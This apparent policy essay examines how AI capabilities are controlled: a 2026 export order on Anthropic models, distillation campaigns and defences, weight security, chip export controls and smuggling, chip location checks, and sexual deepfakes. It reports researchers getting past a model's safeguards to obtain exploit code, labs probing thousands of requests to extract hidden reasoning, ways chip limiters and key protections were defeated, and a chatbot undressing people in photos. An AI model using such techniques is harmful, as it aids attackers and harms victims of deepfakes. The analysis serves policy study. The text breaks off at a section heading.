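Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States.

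The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, said the report had made the White House worry about China's access to the model. The administration had already tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios story relayed by 9to5Mac.

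Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. When it repeated the test, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the Amazon technique gave attackers only what they could already get elsewhere. But officials also had to consider what else people might get out of a model whose safeguards had a known flaw three days after its release. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) criticized the order in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, but even they accepted that a model with Mythos's abilities could give a hostile state a real advantage if its safeguards failed.

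### Is access to a model an export?

Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country, even if nothing crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, doubts that answering a foreign national's question counts as a release.

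A user of a hosted model sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau wrote that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

According to the essay, the department would probably reply that distillation makes access equivalent to release, since a rival can train its own model on enough of the hosted model's answers. The rules on deemed exports are an awkward precedent for that argument because they exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

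The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested another legal argument, that an individual answer counts as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. However, the letter named the two models and no particular answers. It also restricted people from every country, although the provision it relied on concerns military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia. The government had a stronger case for restricting foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because access to the weights probably is a release.

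A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the models' output is information the government may not restrict. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### Immediate obedience and excessive reach

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and obeyed it the same evening. The government had to supervise only one company, which was in the United States and could switch the models off without its customers' cooperation. In the compliance condition, p was close to 1 because officials could check directly whether Fable still worked. F was also large, as Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company relied heavily on federal contracts and was preparing to sell shares to the public. By contrast, Russia tried for two years to block Telegram, whose owners were beyond its reach, and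 failed.

The order affected far more people than it targeted because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A provider may know a customer's payment card, email address and apparent location, but none of these establishes citizenship. If 50 million foreign nationals used a model and a hurried check wrongly passed 1% of them, 500,000 would still have access without a licence. Anthropic could be certain of complying only by cutting off everyone, so Americans also lost access to a model that the company said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

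The total shutdown probably also stopped some users whom a nationality check would have missed. Chinese laboratories were already accessing Claude through accounts with false identities, and someone with an American's stolen documents would have passed the check. A false identity cannot give anyone access to a model that is switched off, but users could still turn to older Claude models and other companies' models.

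On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so legitimate users still faced some disruption after the order ended.

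### What competitors made of it

Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, used the order to promote GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it released the next day. Its founder lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". Sakana AI, a Japanese company, advertised its Fugu Ultra system as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser reported that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. The two writers thought trust would be hard to rebuild, but did not say how many customers had switched.

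*Model Panic*, an essay from the free-market think tank R Street, argued that restricting a model does not contain its abilities. Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations in April. Within weeks two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, reported comparable results from older open-weight models, which they ran in parallel on the same software. This is good evidence that skilled people can do without the best model for some tasks, but less good evidence that the restriction achieved nothing, because it is easier to search software in which someone has already found serious flaws than to find them first. The restriction also gave the selected organisations a few weeks to make repairs.

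### Distillation as a test against determined users

Anthropic's customers could do little about the June order. Competitors who want to copy Claude are a harder test of control over hosted models, because they have money, skilled engineers and a strong reason to keep trying. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in early 2025, and the White House made the same accusation against Moonshot in the dispute over Kimi K3. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also reported that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

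By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories of further campaigns. It gave these counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
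| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and saved the answers for training. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind them.

Bans alone did little to stop campaigns of this size. When Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. Suppose a new account costs $20 to set up and collects 1,000 exchanges an hour. If the provider closes it after two days, each exchange costs 0.04 cents in account fees. Closing it after two hours raises that to one cent, but 100 million exchanges would still cost only $1 million, which a large company can easily afford.

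### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic therefore tried to make each exchange less useful for distillation. A model like Claude writes out its reasoning before answering, and a student model learns more from this text than from the answer alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) relays a test in which a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. Summaries thus make distillation less effective, but a student can still learn a lot from them.

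Anthropic hides the full reasoning, and the laboratories looked for ways to make Claude reveal it. According to Anthropic, one of them tried more than 12,000 different requests, most of which failed, and then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. In Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, the company described its response. 许's account divides it into three layers:

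- Access: new accounts can no longer alter the earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones.
- Detection: a classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning and wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.
- Cost: accounts that keep trying face tighter limits on use, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

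Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported the company's statement that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. The figure can include only extraction that Anthropic recognises.

The difference between a tenfold and a hundredfold reduction matters. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange when he estimated the size of the February campaigns. At that rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. A 90% reduction would leave at least 150 billion, still far more than the 20 billion Lambert's team used for one stage of training its Olmo 3 model. A 99% reduction would leave 15 to 38 billion, roughly what one such stage needs.

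A provider loses revenue when it enforces these rules, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic said it had turned away meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. Its competitors may be less willing to do so, and a laboratory needs only one good model to copy. Zhipu eventually stopped trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. Anthropic's defences thus protected its best model but shifted some of the distillation to other models. Anthropic has urged other developers to adopt similar measures.

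### How much distillation explains

Enforcement against distillation slows Chinese developers only as much as they depend on distillation. Wildeford argued in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that copying lets them undercut American companies that must recover billions in research costs. Lambert was more doubtful in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in February. He accepted that the exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve their models, but did not think distillation was crucial to the abilities of Chinese models.

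One of Lambert's reasons was that a stronger model's answers sometimes make a model trained on them worse, so a laboratory needs good researchers to use them well. Another was that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts, and another model's answers cannot replace those. He also thought that completely preventing distillation was almost impossible and that restricting chips would achieve more.

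His point about reinforcement learning still holds, but the scale has grown since he wrote. He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, and by Anthropic's count DeepSeek made 80 times as many in two weeks of July. Dean Ball, like Lambert, doubted that distillation explained Kimi K3. Ball works for OpenAI, which has complained about distillation since 2025, so his doubts are harder to attribute to commercial interest than Anthropic's alarm is.

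The best evidence that the defences had an effect comes from a November Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but had not finished it. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. The person also expected new American limits on computing power to delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

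A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and Z.ai was still making progress by other means. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs as well as models three or four times as large. Also, a delay at Z.ai gives defenders extra time only if no other developer, such as Moonshot, publishes an equally dangerous model first.

### Keeping the weights secret

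All of a provider's powers over a model depend on nobody else having the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted them on the forum 4chan, and copies spread faster than Meta could have them removed.

Meta had sent the weights to many people, so one dishonest recipient was enough to leak them, and nobody had to break into Meta's computers. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking a file, the chance that at least one does is 1 - 0.995^1000, or about 99%. With ten recipients it is about 5%. Customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, which avoids this risk, but employees and hackers may still be able to copy them.

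In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, identified 38 ways to steal weights and proposed five security levels. Each level should stop attackers with roughly these resources:

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
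| 3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

Their recommendations included keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting which employees can access them and planning for dishonest staff. They thought protection against the strongest attackers would take years of work and help from governments.

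Companies reveal little about how close they are to the higher levels. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that targeted it specifically, which roughly matches the third level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that no theft had been confirmed. This is only weak reassurance, since a state agency that had stolen weights would have little reason to announce it.

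One defence against the theft of model weights relies on the size of the files. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, and customers hardly notice because the model's answers are short. If a model's weights fill one terabyte and taking out more than 10 gigabytes a day sets off an alarm, a thief needs 100 days to take them all without triggering it, which gives the security team time to discover the theft before it is complete.

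A provider can do almost nothing to control a complete copy of a model once it has left the provider's servers. If someone had stolen the weights of Mythos 5 before 12 June, the Commerce Department's order would have cut off every lawful user without stopping the stolen copy from running.

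## Export controls on AI chips

Someone who has stolen a model's weights still needs chips to run them, and training a new model takes far more chips. Governments have reason to think chips are easier to control than software. Chips can't be copied over the internet, and a leading one costs tens of thousands of dollars. There are also few companies to supervise, because Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of those.

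Developers also need chips in very large numbers. A training run takes roughly

t = C / (n × s × u)

where C is the number of operations, n the number of chips, s each chip's top speed and u the share of that speed it reaches in practice. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If u is 40%, 100,000 H100s complete 10^26 operations in a month, while 1,000 take nearly eight years.

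Smuggled chips do less damage than leaked model weights, because each chip adds only its own computing power, while anyone can copy a leaked model. Stopping 90% of the chips blocks about 90% of the computing power, so an imperfect control can still be useful. But it works only until training ends, because the finished model is a file that can be copied like any other.

### The American rules since 2022

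In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes how Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department extended the restrictions to those models a year later.

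Nvidia then designed the weaker H20, and China imported almost $18 billion worth before the United States began requiring a licence for it in April 2025. The American government relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

Other rules target China's ability to make its own chips. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added export controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

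The United States has also relaxed some controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* let companies apply to sell China some more powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200. Shipments of each product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what American customers received, and buyers had to keep out unauthorised remote users.

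### How many chips smugglers moved

Smuggling seems to have grown after legal substitutes became unavailable. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but by early 2024 industry sources were describing large H100 smuggling operations. Typically, a company in a third country, such as Malaysia or Singapore, buys servers lawfully and sends them on to China. Reselling them inside China is legal.

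Estimates of how many chips are smuggled are necessarily rough. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, drew on press reports and 132 listings for restricted chips in three Chinese online marketplaces. It estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, but thought the true number could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled to China through 2025. The first started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, covering about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this figure because some allegations might be wrong and some chips might not have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling, with a middle estimate of 25%, partly because detection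 rates are about 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud.

Estimates of the total number of smuggled chips depend heavily on the assumed detection rate. If 100,000 chips have been detected, a rate of 10% implies a total of one million, while a rate of 80% implies 125,000.

For its second method, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. Epoch AI combined the two into an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

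Both methods rely on journalists and count some of the same chips, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips on that route alone.

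Enforcement made the chips more expensive. In one case on Epoch AI's list, 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of about $50 million sold for $103 million. A Chinese laboratory that pays double gets half as many chips for its money, even if customs officers never stop a shipment.

### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

American and Singaporean prosecutors have brought several large cases. The charges are allegations except where a defendant has pleaded guilty.

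| Case | Made public | Goods involved | First outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men in Singapore | February 2025 | Servers worth about $390 million | Fraud charges |
| ALX Solutions, California | August 2025 | About 1,600 H100s | Two people charged |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | November 2025 | 400 older A100s | Four people charged |
| Hao Global, Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | Guilty plea |
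| Supermicro employees | March 2026 | Servers worth $2.5 billion | Indictment |

The Supermicro case is by far the largest in the table. Prosecutors allege that employees of the American server maker sold servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes messages about supplying Russia as well as China.

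Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, is the other very large case. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, put Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. The imports included at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI valued the missing 50,000 at about $1.7 billion, though it allowed that none of them may have gone to China.

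Enforcement was slow. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that prosecutors had unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers for Megaspeed. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

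Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations. If undetected smuggling is similarly concentrated, officials could stop much of it by watching a few dozen large buyers. But the profits would still encourage smuggling. In the deal for 2,000 chips, the resale price was $53 million higher than the manufacturer's price. Even if a quarter of such deals led to punishment, the punishment would have to seem as bad as losing more than $200 million to deter someone indifferent to risk. Prison may well seem that bad to an executive in California, but a broker in China has almost no chance of being imprisoned.

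### Renting chips abroad and the rule of November 2026

Chinese companies can use chips in other countries instead of smuggling them home. Fortune (2025) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia in March with hard drives full of data, to train models on Nvidia servers there and take the results home. Others rented machines over the internet. American rules generally allowed this unless the customer was on a sanctions list or planned a forbidden use.

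The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to their foreign subsidiaries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs a licence too. Operators that already had such customers must obtain one by 17 February 2027. Systems that recommend products or posts on commercial websites are exempt.

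The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The bureau also threatened to penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to the US.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the limit as 12 million points of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. By the formula above, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. But they could train a model with 23 billion active parameters on 36 trillion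 tokens in six months, because that takes only about 5 × 10^24 operations. The rule therefore blocks the largest training runs much more effectively than it blocks efficient ones.

Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large training run between linked sites. It might still be able to answer users' questions from many separate sites, each below the limit. Enforcement also depends on what suppliers and operators know about who owns their customers. They have to investigate this, but a front company that deceived a server maker could also deceive a data centre operator.

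Early signs suggest that the rule is having some effect. People familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the November report carried by The Business Times, that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule could also further delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The newspaper also reported that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October. The price may have fallen for other reasons, and a company that wants the rule changed has a reason to describe its effects as severe.

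Slower releases would give defenders more time, provided other developers of open-weight models slow down too. Suppose the frontier advances steadily and a developer's models are three months behind it at release, about the lag Raschka found for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the developer releases a model every six months, its newest model is six months behind on average and nine at most. Releasing one every twelve months raises the average lag to nine months and the maximum to fifteen.

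### Competitive models built under the controls

Chinese developers have worked under chip controls for four years and have produced models close to the best. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) placed China "at the frontier of the global model race", citing GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on only 2,048 H800s. Allen pointed out that a Chinese company which had used H100s would have had good reason to hide it, because disclosure would reveal a violation of American law.

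Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues from this record that export controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI. Defenders of the controls can answer that much of the hardware used for these models was legal because earlier rules allowed the H800, the H20 and the rental of machines abroad. On that view, the models show what happens under loose controls, and the November rule is the first real test of strict ones. Neither side can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited chips.

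The difference in hardware between the United States and China is large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to estimate the computing capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They put it at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is the world's largest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

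By these estimates, smugglers brought about eight times as much computing power into China as the Horinger site contains. That is embarrassing for American enforcers, but it also suggests that Chinese companies still depend heavily on foreign chips.

### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia under Huang, have argued that the controls will eventually undermine their own purpose, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money, experience and customers willing to adapt their software to its chips. There is evidence of such a shift. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, relayed a report that Z.ai had built a very large data centre using only Chinese chips and switched on part of it. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running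 popular models and beginning to train them.

The reply is that Huawei is limited more by production capacity than by a lack of customers. Shilov (2026) reported in September, in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for China. Huawei already sells everything it makes, so extra demand does little for it. In the same month, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated that Huawei would produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI identified high-bandwidth memory, which the 2024 controls restrict, as the main bottleneck. It thought Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone.

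Selling China better chips also has a drawback. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. And the Chinese government restricted the H20 even when it was available, so it evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not the United States limits exports.

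The objection is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI expects China's memory shortage to ease towards 2030, although it expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind even then. Profits earned in a protected market could pay for the research that later closes the gap. The controls may therefore produce a large advantage this decade but a stronger competitor in the next, a tradeoff that makes sense only if the coming years matter most.

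### A limit built into a chip: Nvidia and the cryptocurrency miners

Rules on sales stop working once a chip reaches the wrong owner, so some officials and researchers want enforcement built into the chip itself. Nvidia tried something similar in February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, when it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut its speed by about half. The company wanted the cards to go to gamers, and it sold separate products to miners.

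Nvidia said that the limiter depended on the chip, its built-in start-up software and the driver, the program through which a computer controls the card, checking one another. The limiter held for less than three weeks. In March Nvidia itself published a test version of the driver containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations, so nobody had to defeat the chip. The company withdrew the file, but people had already copied it.

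The revised limiter on later cards lasted longer. By August 2021 miners had restored the cards to about 70% of their normal speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the revised limiter had kept the cards below full speed for roughly three quarters of the time they could be used to mine it. It is much less clear that gamers benefited, since miners kept buying limited cards while mining was profitable enough.

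Limits on AI chips could have the same weaknesses as those in this episode. A company that can sign software to relax a limit can also release that software by accident or have it stolen. A program that removes such a limit is another case of "break once, run everywhere". Limiting AI training would also be harder than limiting Ethereum mining was, because training more closely resembles other heavy computation.

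### Location checks

Most current proposals would only establish where a chip is. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key that never leaves it. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion may have caused the delay.

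Such a check can work without disabling chips, because a chip that stops responding gives officials a reason to visit the company that bought it. In Megaspeed's case, regular checks might have revealed within weeks that 50,000 chips were missing. These checks would raise p, the chance of punishment, for the buyer, who is easier to find than whoever has the chips now. Some visits would be to legitimate owners who had switched their machines off or kept them offline for security.

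The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported, and would require exporters to report chips that had been moved or tampered with. It had not become law by mid-November 2026, when ABC News listed AI chip tracking among the proposals still before the Senate. The House had passed a separate bill to extend export controls to remote access.

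A location check is reliable only if the chip protects its secret key, which depends on a root of trust like those in consoles and phones. An owner who extracts the key can use a small computer in Singapore to answer location checks for a chip in Shenzhen. In October 2025 *TEE.fail*, a study by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, showed that someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from similarly protected areas of current Intel and AMD server processors. The researchers could also use their results to undermine the proof of integrity that Nvidia's AI chips provide.

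Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against physical attacks of this kind, because they designed their protection for customers who trust whoever runs the building. Microsoft designed the Xbox One to resist its owner, and its security held for over twelve years, so an AI chip designed the same way could probably resist physical attacks much better than Intel's and AMD's chips do. But its attackers would have more money to spend than people who attack consoles. If a smuggled AI chip sells for $25,000 above the official price, a smuggler could spend $5,000 on defeating each chip's protection and still make a large profit.

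Nvidia opposes mandatory controls. After Chinese regulators questioned it in July 2025 about possible back doors in the H20, the company said its chips had none and should have none, since a hidden switch would give hackers and hostile states something to attack. That argument applies more to remote shutdown than to location checks, although foreign customers may distrust both. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had developed software to show which country a chip is in. The software is optional, so it will help an honest cloud company track its equipment but is unlikely to catch a smuggler.

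## Sexual deepfakes made without consent

Sexual deepfakes are images or videos, made or altered with AI, that show a real person naked or in a sexual situation. Anyone with a phone and an ordinary photograph can make one, whereas so few companies buy AI chips by the thousand that officials know roughly whom to watch. Most people think it is wrong to make a sexual deepfake without the person's consent, and several governments punish it, so the case tests norms and enforcement together. Each deepfake harms a particular person, so a measure that prevents half of them is worth having.

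### What people think and what they do

Disapproval is widespread but uneven. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025. It found that 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but most thought that crimes such as phone theft do more harm. About a quarter accepted or felt neutral about making, viewing, sharing or selling them without consent. The child-safety group Thorn (2025) surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 84% said such images cause harm.

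In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues asked 315 Americans about imagined cases of sexual deepfakes. Respondents strongly opposed creating the images and opposed sharing them even more, but some found it more acceptable to seek them out.

Only a small minority of people admit to making or sharing sexual deepfakes without consent. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 1.8% said they had done so and 2.2% said they had been victims. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, dates that survey to mid-2023. Umbach later led a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026), 3.2% said they had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake without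 consent. The figure was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. The total is close to the American figure, presumably because the researchers weighted the countries by population. Far more respondents, 18%, had deliberately viewed such images.

The practice has also reached schools. Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* describes a survey of 1,314 Americans aged 13 to 17. Nearly one in five had made sexual AI images or knew someone who had, and nearly two thirds of that group said the images involved people they knew.

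All these figures are uncertain. Shame leads some people to deny what they have done, and many victims never learn that an image exists, so surveys can undercount both groups. But careless answers inflate estimates of rare behaviour in online surveys. If 1% of respondents ticked "yes" without reading the question, nearly a third of the 3.2% who said yes would be false positives.

### Norms without an audience

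The people who condemn deepfakes and the people who make them may mostly be different people, which would partly explain the gap between belief and conduct. The quarter of British respondents who did not object is a group several times larger than the number of offenders, and could include all of them. Desroches and colleagues found that not objecting was more common among men under 45, people who watch pornography and people with misogynistic attitudes.

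Some offenders understand the harm. In the three-country study, 22% of those who made deepfakes said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. More often, people said they were experimenting with the technology or showing off, and those who shared images mostly called it a joke.

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake alone at home may feel guilt but risks no loss of standing, and people on an anonymous forum can even reward the act. Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a 4chan community devoted to these images in *It Takes a Forum*. More than 95% of the comments were anonymous, and when someone shared a file for customising an image model, about 90% of the reactions were positive. Members were following a social norm of their own group, which favoured sharing.

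Making the act public does not necessarily restore the wider norm. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X openly asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. Techdirt recounted that Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, requested a picture of himself in a bikini and replied "perfect". A norm depends on people expecting others to follow it, and that expectation weakens when they see many violations and the owner joking along.

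### Prosecuting the people who make and share images

The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It does not punish someone who makes a deepfake of an adult and keeps it private. Britain went further in June 2025, when Parliament also made it an offence to create such a deepfake. In April 2025, only 14% of the people Desroches and colleagues surveyed knew about the existing law on deepfakes, so its penalties could not deter the rest.

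The first conviction under the American law came in April 2026, when an Ohio man pleaded guilty. According to crypto.news, he had used more than 100 AI models to make sexual images of six adults and sent them to the victims' colleagues and families. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a court sentenced him to 15 years. He had also threatened victims with violence and produced child abuse material, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for a single deepfake.

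In May the government charged two more men, whose fake nudes of famous women had drawn millions of views (Offenhartz, 2026, *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*). The Department of Justice has also seized the domain names of deepfake sites and shared evidence with French authorities, who made an arrest in Nice.

These cases barely change an ordinary offender's risk of prosecution. If 2.6% is right for the United States, about 7 million American adults have made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake. If only a tenth of them have published one since the law took effect, even 100 prosecutions would give each a risk of about one in 7,000. The risk is higher for someone who sends images to a victim's family or workplace, because the victim can often guess who did it. In the three-country study, offenders most often targeted current or former partners. Criminal law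 is therefore better suited to harassment by an acquaintance than to anonymous posts about strangers.

### What happened on the forums

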